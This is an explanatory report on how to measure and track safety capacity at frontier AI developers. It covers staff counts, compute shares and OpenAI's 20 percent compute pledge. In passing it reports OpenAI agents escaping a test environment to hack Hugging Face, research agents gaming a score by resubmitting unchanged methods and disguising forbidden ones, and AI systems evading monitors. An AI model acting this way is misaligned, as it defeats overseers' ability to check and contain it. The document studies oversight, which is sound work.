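# Measuring and externally tracking safety capacity at AI developers

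## What safety capacity means at an AI developer

Safety capacity is the staff, computing power, money and decision-making power that a company has available for making its AI systems safe. The term matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how such a company divides its computing power ("compute") among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. A chip working on one of these does nothing for the other two, and roughly the same is true of an engineer's week. Because developers rarely publish the real split, the paper's reference scenario assumes that 45 percent of compute goes to customers, 50 percent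 to stronger models and 5 percent to safety.

Developers rarely publish the other figures either. In 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to answer. The figure of 373 in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, is an outside firm's estimate from public web pages.

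### Inputs, powers, activities and outcomes

Safety capacity consists of a developer's inputs to safety work and the powers of the people who do it. Activities and outcomes come later, if the developer uses that capacity. Suppose a developer employs ten people to find out whether its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. The inputs are the ten people, their chips and their salaries. Their ability to hold the model back if they find that it could help is a power. The activities are testing the model and monitoring it once customers have it. The outcome is whether anyone builds the weapon with the model's help.

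*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI systems are taking over AI research, distinguishes oversight capacity from the oversight a company achieves. "Oversight capacity" is the expertise, human labour and monitoring tools that let a company understand and correct its own research process. A company can have all of these and still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. The paper adds a third quantity, the amount of oversight the work demands, and is ultimately concerned with the gap between the amount demanded and the amount achieved. A safety team can therefore stay the same size and become inadequate because there is more to check.

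Outcomes would be the best thing to measure, but they are the hardest to see. An incident that a safety team prevented usually leaves no public record. Incidents that do happen are counted only if somebody notices them, so a developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems that try to sabotage or evade a company's research process may also evade detection, which could leave the recorded number well below the true one. Evidence from outcomes also comes late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's containment from the incident, but only after it had failed.

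Activities are partly visible, since developers publish test results when they release a model but choose which results to include. Powers appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. How these powers are used can differ a good deal from the written policy, and the difference shows up in meetings that outsiders do not attend.

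Outsiders mostly track inputs, such as staff and chips, because information about them is easier to find. Employees list their jobs on LinkedIn, and some of what a company spends on buying or renting chips is reported in the press or in its accounts. Inputs are therefore convenient to track, but nobody has shown that they are the part of safety capacity that matters most.

### Why anyone tracks it

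When a developer says that its model is safe, part of the claim concerns the model and part concerns the company's future conduct. The company is implying that it will test the next version, watch for misuse, and act if a threshold is crossed in the meantime. An outsider with access to the model can check some of the first part by testing it. The second part depends on the company having staff to do this work. The company can cut the team, take away its compute or move it under a different executive without immediately changing how the model behaves.

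OpenAI changed its safety chain of command in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, the company put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, then told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He may well be right, but an executive who answers for both research output and safety might also weigh a delay differently from one who answers for safety alone. No test of the model could determine which of these effects the reorganisation had.

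Chen also wrote in his memo to staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. This is a second reason to watch capacity, because it meant that what Chan and colleagues call demand was rising.

Developers' assurances are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, according to the expert panel behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, which grades nine companies, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, it reports that leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from the companies' commercial and legislative conduct, and it calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do.

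### What counts as safety work

Six kinds of work come up again and again when people count safety staff or safety spending.

- Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee.
- Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping with weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.
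- Safeguards work builds the filters, refusals and monitoring that stop customers from misusing a model.
- Trust and safety deals with everyday harms to users and the public, such as fraud, abuse and effects on mental health. Social media companies had such teams long before chatbots.
- Information security keeps intruders away from the company's systems, above all from the model itself, since a thief with a copy can strip out the safeguards.

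Nearly all of these six kinds of work also help sell the product. A model that does what its user intended is both better aligned and more useful, so a developer indifferent to catastrophe would still pay for a good deal of alignment research. Interpretability can help engineers debug a training run, safeguards reassure corporate customers, and security protects trade secrets as well as the public. Dangerous-capability evaluation has perhaps the weakest commercial case, although testing how well a model writes attack code also measures how well it codes. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

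In principle, a count of safety capacity should probably include only work that the developer would not have done for profit alone. This requires knowing what the company would have done if it had no safety concerns, which the company itself may not know. Most counts therefore use job titles and team names, which can miss safety work done by other teams. Anthropic objects that safety at the company is "not siloed into one function", as quoted in Mint. If an engineer on a product team spends one day a week on preventing misuse, for example, a count of titles will miss a fifth of a full-time equivalent (one person's full working time).

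Job titles can also overstate safety capacity. Marketing Brew found OpenAI advertising for someone to shape how its "technical safety work is externally communicated". The advertisement mentions safety repeatedly, but the job is in communications. Whoever holds it may be useful to the public, but does not make any model safer in the way that an evaluator does.

### One firm, three percentages

The share of employees a developer reports as safety staff can depend mainly on which jobs it counts. For example, a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees might have 30 alignment researchers, 50 safeguards engineers and 70 security staff. It could accurately report 3 percent by counting only the alignment researchers, 8 percent by adding the safeguards engineers, or 15 percent by also adding the security staff. The share also depends on the denominator. If 300 of the 1,000 employees do research, the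 same 30 alignment researchers make up 10 percent of research staff.

If the firm then moves 15 people from alignment research into security, the broad figure stays at 15 percent but the narrow one halves to 1.5 percent. A reader who sees only the broad figure each year will miss the change.

Counting security staff as safety staff can raise a developer's safety share considerably, because security teams are large and a company needs them anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version of Anthropic's framework then under review, in which the company expected its security standard to require "roughly 5–10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work. In the invented firm, that would be 50 to 100 people, a range that includes its 70 security staff. A developer that met such a standard could report a "safety" share of 5 to 10 percent without employing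 any alignment researchers.

### The five proposed indicators

People who want to track safety capacity from year to year have five main candidates.

| Indicator | What it divides by what | Who could observe it | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | Safety staff ÷ all employees, or ÷ research staff only | The personnel department; outsiders roughly, from LinkedIn and company pages | It falls when the company hires salespeople, even if no safety researcher leaves |
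| Compute share | Compute used for safety work ÷ all compute in the same period | The company's own engineers; a cloud provider can tell training from customer use, but not easily safety from capability research | The company decides which jobs on its chips carry the label "safety" |
| Safety budget | Spending on safety ÷ total research spending | Finance staff and auditors; investors only if the accounts itemise it | It can rise because chips got dearer, with no extra work done |
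| Authority of safety leads | No natural ratio; usually a judgement on whether the person or committee formally responsible for safety can stop a release | Directors and senior staff; outsiders see only the published rules | A veto exists on paper, and the chief executive can override it |
| Attrition rate | Departures in a period ÷ average headcount in that period | The personnel department; outsiders from profiles and public resignations | A new hire and the founder of the team each count as one departure |

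These five indicators overlap. A safety budget mostly pays for people and compute, so it tends to move with the first two indicators, and adding all three counts some of the same capacity twice. Authority is the only one of the five that measures power directly. Attrition is a rate of change, and it fluctuates sharply in a small team. With an average headcount of 30, three departures produce an attrition rate of 10 percent.

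A percentage also doesn't show the absolute amount. In Gan's scenario, the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety provides twice as much compute six months later. A developer that promises a share of its compute therefore needs to state what total the share is based on, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research. None of the five ratios accounts for workload either. If a developer releases twice as many models with the same safety team, the headcount ratio does not change.

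Headcount will probably also become a weaker measure of safety capacity as AI systems take over more research tasks, because a company may get the same safety work done with fewer people and more compute. Chan and colleagues expect that falling headcount could reduce oversight capacity, but also that automated tools could increase it. A drop in safety staff in 2026 is therefore harder to interpret than the same drop would have been in 2020, unless the compute figure is also available.

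Most of the practical difficulty lies in the third column of the table. Companies already hold nearly all of this information. Chan and colleagues rate headcount and compute as moderately to highly feasible for a developer to report, since personnel departments keep staff records and companies track chip use closely to control costs. They also rate compute figures as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from them, and caution that outsiders would struggle to verify numbers that companies collect themselves.

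Outsiders working inside the company might do better. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, with exceptions that include model architectures. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors may talk to researchers and see materials that include source code, training data and monitoring systems. The materials he quotes do not include staff lists or compute ledgers, and the first assessments concern models and safeguards. If employees told one of the four, Apollo Research, that a safety team had lost half its people, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally attested to it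 or Apollo could establish it independently.

The table leaves out culture, which some people who have worked at AI developers consider the most important factor. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his explanation, in which he argues for looking deeper than specific rules or new laws: "We need to talk about culture." A developer could have a large, well-funded safety team with a formal veto while other staff treat the team's warnings as an obstacle to be managed. None of the five indicators would measure that directly. Robinson's resignation would add one departure to the attrition rate, but only if whoever calculates it counts writers of safety reports as safety staff.

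## Counting safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, her Bloomberg column of 18 March, Olson (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 safety staff in total. That is about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Three of the four companies disputed the estimate.

### How Glass.ai reached 373

After the companies declined to give her figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to investigate. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. According to the reprint in Mint, such work covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't send users "spiralling into psychosis".

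Glass.ai counted broadly, which Olson describes as giving the companies the benefit of the doubt. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Of the 373 people it found, 119 were at Anthropic and 254 were at the other three companies combined.

Some of these choices push the figure up. People who report flaws for a reward are usually not employees, so they may be counted in the 373 but not in the 11,000. They also fit poorly with Olson's description of the 373 as working "full time" on safety. Other features of the method push the figure down, since a crawler cannot find a researcher who has no LinkedIn profile and whom the company never mentions. Olson accepts that the analysis probably misses some relevant staff. The generic titles could push the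 figure either way, because a member of technical staff might work on safeguards or on making the model faster. Olson does not explain how Glass.ai told the two apart.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman said "an extensive team" across the company contributed to safety. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". xAI did not respond.

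Anthropic's reply is the most useful of these because it defines safety staff as people whose day job is reducing risks. A personnel department can count those people, even if some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic said the true number is materially higher than 119, so it presumably has some idea of what the number is.

There is also some reason to think Anthropic is right about the direction of the error. Anthropic once said in its framework that it expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and related areas, and 5 percent of 2,380 employees is 119. If Anthropic had more than 2,380 employees at the time of the crawl and had staffed security as it expected to, its security staff alone would have outnumbered everyone Glass.ai found there.

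A developer could settle how many safety staff it has by publishing the sizes of its teams. According to Olson, what the labs disclose about safety staffing "amounts to nothing".

Even an exact count of safety staff would not measure how much they get done. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen of DeepMind's 4,000 or so employees did most of its work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses this as an example of a humanitarian project that attracted far more publicity than staff. But it also shows that a dozen people can be enough for a well-chosen problem, so it is weak support for her column about how few safety staff there are.

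### A much lower count

In September 2025, half a year before Olson's column, Stephen McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety work. He also counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He did not list xAI, but his technical figures for Olson's other three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, add up to 85. His estimate for the whole field of AI safety, including universities, nonprofits and government bodies, was about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimate.

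McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their size from their websites. For the large developers, he looked at published research agendas and papers and estimated how many people worked on them full time. He included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. This method misses engineers who maintain misuse filters and never publish. It also makes a secretive company look smaller than an open one with the same number of safety staff.

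One reader was surprised by how low the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating teams that had grown quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which would raise the effective total. Another reader, an academic, objected that McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. This left out many researchers who do safety work under another name and included some employees of safety organisations who do other work. The academic expected the omissions to be the larger error.

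McAleese may also have overcounted in places. He listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing very advanced AI. McAleese accepted that he might have to lower the figure. His technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and both rows seem to count towards the total.

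Anthropic's figure in the Glass.ai count is three times McAleese's. The company's growth in the six months between the counts might explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from their different definitions of safety staff. McAleese aimed to count people advancing technical safety research, whereas Glass.ai included anyone who seemed to be making AI safe for human use, even temporary fellows.

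### All staff or research staff

The ratio of 3.4 percent depends just as much on the denominator of 11,000 employees. If two-fifths of those employees did research, the same 373 people would equal 8.5 percent of research staff, and if only a quarter did, 13.6 percent. Neither figure is quite a share of research staff, because some of the 373 are not researchers. Anyone who limits the denominator to research staff should limit the numerator in the same way.

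Chan and colleagues offer a reasonable rule for counting safety staff. Metric 11 of their 14 is researcher headcount by team, which lets readers compare trust and safety with pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). The count excludes business, operational, marketing and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models. A company reporting this way could not raise its safety share by classifying its lawyers as safety staff, and hiring more salespeople would not lower it.

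Sales hiring has been large enough to affect safety staff's share of all employees. Sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles over about a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings*. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. If it hires 600 salespeople, its safety staff fall from 3.3 to 2.8 percent of all employees but remain 10 percent of researchers.

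Outsiders do not know the total number of employees very precisely either. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database on AI companies, finds that staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic appear only sporadically and may already be months old when reported. To estimate current staff, it assumes that each company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. Using the old figure uncorrected would be less accurate. If a company doubles its staff every year, a six-month-old count is about 29 percent too low, and dividing this month's safety staff by it makes the ratio about 41 percent too high.

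Research staff is probably the better denominator for comparing developers, because the ratio then shows how a company divides its scarce technical staff between safety and everything else. The all-staff ratio also depends on how much the company is selling.

### When safety is everyone's job

Anthropic also told Olson that it had embedded safety across all its key teams. Musk has made a stronger claim about xAI. According to the blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, after xAI's safety team left, Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety".

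A company can employ a large safety team and ignore it. The obvious remedy is to give the team power, because dissolving it would leave the product teams just as free to ignore risks, with fewer people to notice them.

Anthropic has specialist safety staff, at least 40 by the lowest estimate above, and says that other teams also do safety work. Musk, by contrast, claims that the work gets done without a specialist team, so if he is wrong, there may be nobody doing it.

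Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety efforts, left in February. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who told The Verge that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company". The same person said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. These claims come from an anonymous former employee, at a time when Musk was saying that xAI had parted with some staff to work faster, so they may reflect a grievance. It is harder to discount the fact that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of children. If safety was everyone's job at xAI, the staff still failed to prevent this.

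The evidence on Anthropic is mixed and rather thin. The blogger thezvi, who talks to staff at several labs, finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere. He also reports that much of the company does not share it, and that some people there expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. If this one blogger's impression is right, Anthropic has embedded safety in some teams and not in others.

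If a company has really integrated safety work across its teams, it should be able to show an auditor evidence of this. The most direct evidence is how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their hours between activities, with the company reporting both the mean and the median. They intend it for tracking automation, but adding a category for safety work would also test whether that work is embedded across teams. Suppose researchers at a company spend an average of 5 percent of their time on safety. If the median is also about 5 percent, the work is spread across the teams. If the median is zero, a few specialists are doing all of it. If safety is nobody's job, both figures will be close to zero. At a company with 1,000 researchers, an average of 5 percent equals 50 full-time staff, but a search of job titles would find none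 of them if the work is spread across teams.

Time records can be padded, so an auditor would also want to know what happens to a product team that skips its safety work. If the team's targets include that work, and missing them counts against its managers, people will probably do it even in a busy week. Without such a target, the team may put the work off to meet a launch date.

A third thing to look for is whether someone else checks an engineer's safety decisions. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, wants the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, people in those fields designed systems and procedures so that no single machine failure or human error would end in tragedy. Robinson thinks that AI labs work with far less redundancy. If the engineer who builds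 a feature also decides whether it is safe, the company has only one chance to catch a mistake. The kind of integration he has in mind would need specialists who check the product teams' work, and a headcount would include them.

OpenAI's July reorganisation shows how hard it is to count safety staff from outside a company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the reorganisation in a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams, whereas the company said that it would involve safety earlier. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A count based on team names would show either no change or the loss of a whole team, depending on which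 account the counter believed. A list of what each member worked on before and after July would resolve most of this uncertainty, and OpenAI could draw one up in a day.

### What headcount misses once agents do research

All these counts rest on the assumption that people do the work, which is becoming less true. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in researcher headcount as one possible sign of automation. Metric 11 covers headcount, seniority and how much researchers differ in performance. A company might estimate performance from salaries, completed targets, code contributions or the compute each person controls. If the differences grow, some researchers may be getting far more out of AI than others.

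A change in headcount is limited evidence of how much safety work has been automated, because funding cycles, the job market and changes of strategy also affect hiring. Automation may not reduce staff at first either. As long as AI can do most of a project but still needs someone to choose its direction, people who can do that become more valuable, and a company may want more of them. A safety team could therefore grow while agents take over most of its experiments.

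The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how far automation has gone in one kind of safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and falling for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, they picked a small open model to repair and three to five public benchmarks to measure progress.

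Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

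The score for a benchmark $b$ is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method gets zero if there is even one benchmark it fails to improve. The researchers also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

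The agents found improvements for all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

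Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could test roughly 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best of those.

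The study's title on Anthropic's blog is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The newer title is more accurate because all ten faults already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the agents could handle a fault that nobody has learned to measure, or one so rare that it hardly ever appears in testing.

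Another experiment was closer to what a developer would want from its safety staff. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap across the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little time, but the agent was optimising its score on the same automated audit that produced both percentages, and the released model's training had to deal with much more than these ten faults.

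The price difference is large enough to affect hiring even if the results are somewhat inflated. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. A developer that wants more methods for reducing sycophancy now has little reason to hire another person to think of them.

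People still have to decide what to measure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. People chose and validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules that the monitor enforced. Those jobs took a small share of the study's hours, but the rest of the work would have been worth little without them.

### Ten people and a thousand agents

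Suppose a developer's safety team consists of ten people and a thousand AI agents. Counting the agents as staff would make little sense, because the company could raise the total from 1,010 to 2,010 by starting another thousand copies. But a headcount of ten would leave out most of the team's work.

One could try to convert agents into full-time equivalents. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents took 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to overtake the best human idea. The human researchers averaged about four ideas per fault at up to eight hours each, or up to 34 researcher-hours. By this very crude estimate, one agent-hour equaled about one researcher-hour, and a thousand agents running day and night would equal about 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks, more than eleven times the number of people Glass.ai found at four companies. This conversion rate applies only to faults with good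 benchmarks. The study gives no rate for identifying dangers in a new model that nobody has thought to test for, and the right rate might be close to zero.

It is also hard for a small staff to supervise many agents. If ten people supervise a thousand agents, the agents work 168,000 hours a week and the people work 400, so each human hour has to cover 420 agent-hours. The agents in Anthropic's study proposed 1,601 methods. One person spending half an hour on each write-up would need about twenty working weeks to read them all, so the researchers relied on AI monitors. The monitoring found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and in some of the others it had tried to disguise a forbidden method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to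 reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

The report should therefore list this team's headcount as ten. The agents belong under compute, since running more of them mainly takes more chips. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether ten people are enough to supervise a thousand agents, but some of Chan and colleagues' other metrics would help. In a controlled test, a developer could instruct an AI system to sabotage the developer's research, then report how often the team's safeguards caught it. The developer could also track how many faults turn up in the agents' work with and without human review, and list what the agents may do without approval. If the team caught 95 percent of planted sabotage last year and 60 percent this year, it has become too small for its workload, even if it still has ten people.

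Counting AI agents as staff would also hide how easily a company can move them off safety work. Cutting a safety team of a thousand people means redundancies, and some of those people will talk to journalists. A developer can move a thousand agents from safety to product research in an afternoon, and anyone tracking the safety team on LinkedIn will still see the same ten people.

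## Measuring the share of compute given to safety

As agents take over research, the share of compute given to safety should stay informative for longer than headcount, because a developer's records of chip use would show if it moved agents off safety work. The two best-known figures, 20 percent at OpenAI and 6 percent at Anthropic, are not directly comparable because they are shares of different things.

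### What the chips do

A frontier developer's chips do four main kinds of work. Training produces new models. Experiments, mostly smaller runs, test ideas before the developer commits a large run to them. Inference means running a finished model, usually to answer customers. Monitoring is inference in which a model checks on a user or another model. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and a monitor screened each action before it went ahead, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

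All four include safety work. For example, teaching a model to refuse requests for nerve agents is training, while running a misuse filter on customers' messages is inference. Splitting compute into training and inference therefore doesn't give the share used for safety.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches what a more useful breakdown might look like, using example numbers.

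| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training that advance capability | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges later feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that barely advances capability | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If only research that barely advances capability counts as safety research, the safety share is 4 percent of all compute, or 5.9 percent of research compute (4 out of 68). Including the misuse classifiers raises it to 8 percent of all compute, or 8.6 percent of the chips in use. Classifiers run more when customers use the models more, so higher sales can raise the broader share without any new safety research.

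The reporting period matters because large training runs are intermittent. Suppose safety work normally gets 10 percent of a company's chips but only 2 percent during a six-week training run. The average for the year is about 9 percent, but a company that reported a single week could truthfully give either 10 or 2 percent.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. The company wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

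OpenAI's 20 percent pledge covers only compute it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI committed that compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to a specific team. It called its Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. The announcement treated work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate, so misuse filters for ChatGPT would presumably not count towards the 20 percent.

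The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

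OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

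All of these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but one said it had been there from the start. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

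Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Other teams could have been using compute on the same problem, and OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Still, if other teams were using the missing compute for superintelligence alignment, OpenAI could easily have told Kahn so but did not.

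That summer five US senators asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, to give the actual percentage (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes as 20 percent for "safety-related research over multiple years". Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not keeping the promise, Kwon could answer without giving one.

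Altman then restated the pledge on social media. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* quotes him as writing that "as we said last july" OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. In July 2023, however, OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment. Broadening the purpose to safety in general makes the pledge easier to meet, because ChatGPT's filters could now count. Omitting "secured to date" makes the pledge, taken literally, much harder to meet.

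### How 20 percent becomes 0.7 percent

Suppose that the pledge covers 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute in each of the four years, and that the company's total compute triples every year. After $t$ years, the pledged amount as a share of current compute is

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{20\%}{3^{t}}$$

The table also shows what happens if OpenAI meant 5 percent a year.

| Years since July 2023 | Total compute (2023 = 1) | 20% of 2023 compute, as a share of the current total | 5% of 2023 compute, as a share of the current total |
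|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Under Altman's wording, safety would keep getting 20 percent of compute as the total grew, so by the third year it would get 27 times as much as if its compute were fixed at 20 percent of the initial total.

The totals over the four years are even further apart. With steady growth, OpenAI would use about 73 times as much compute in that period as its 2023 chips could supply in one year. Giving safety 20 percent of the 2023 compute each year would amount to 1.1 percent of that total, and giving it 5 percent each year would amount to 0.3 percent. Altman's version would give safety about 73 times as much compute as the 5 percent reading.

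"Secured" is ambiguous too. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had contracted for. If contracts signed by July 2023 covered most of the compute OpenAI expected to have over the next four years, the pledge was far larger than the table suggests, at least until the company signed more contracts.

The tripling is an approximation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If a dollar also buys more computing power each year, OpenAI's capacity has probably grown faster than that, and the fixed pledge has shrunk faster as a share of it. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, the pledge falls from 20 percent of compute to 5 percent after one year and 0.3 percent after three.

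A falling share might be harmless if safety research mainly needs a certain quantity of compute, because a fixed amount can still run the same experiments as in 2023. Gan instead assumes that progress in safety depends on the share. Neither assumption is obviously right, but OpenAI's plan makes the fixed amount look inadequate. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". If OpenAI's total compute triples each year, even all of its 2023 compute would be less than 4 percent of the total by 2026.

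### One week at Anthropic

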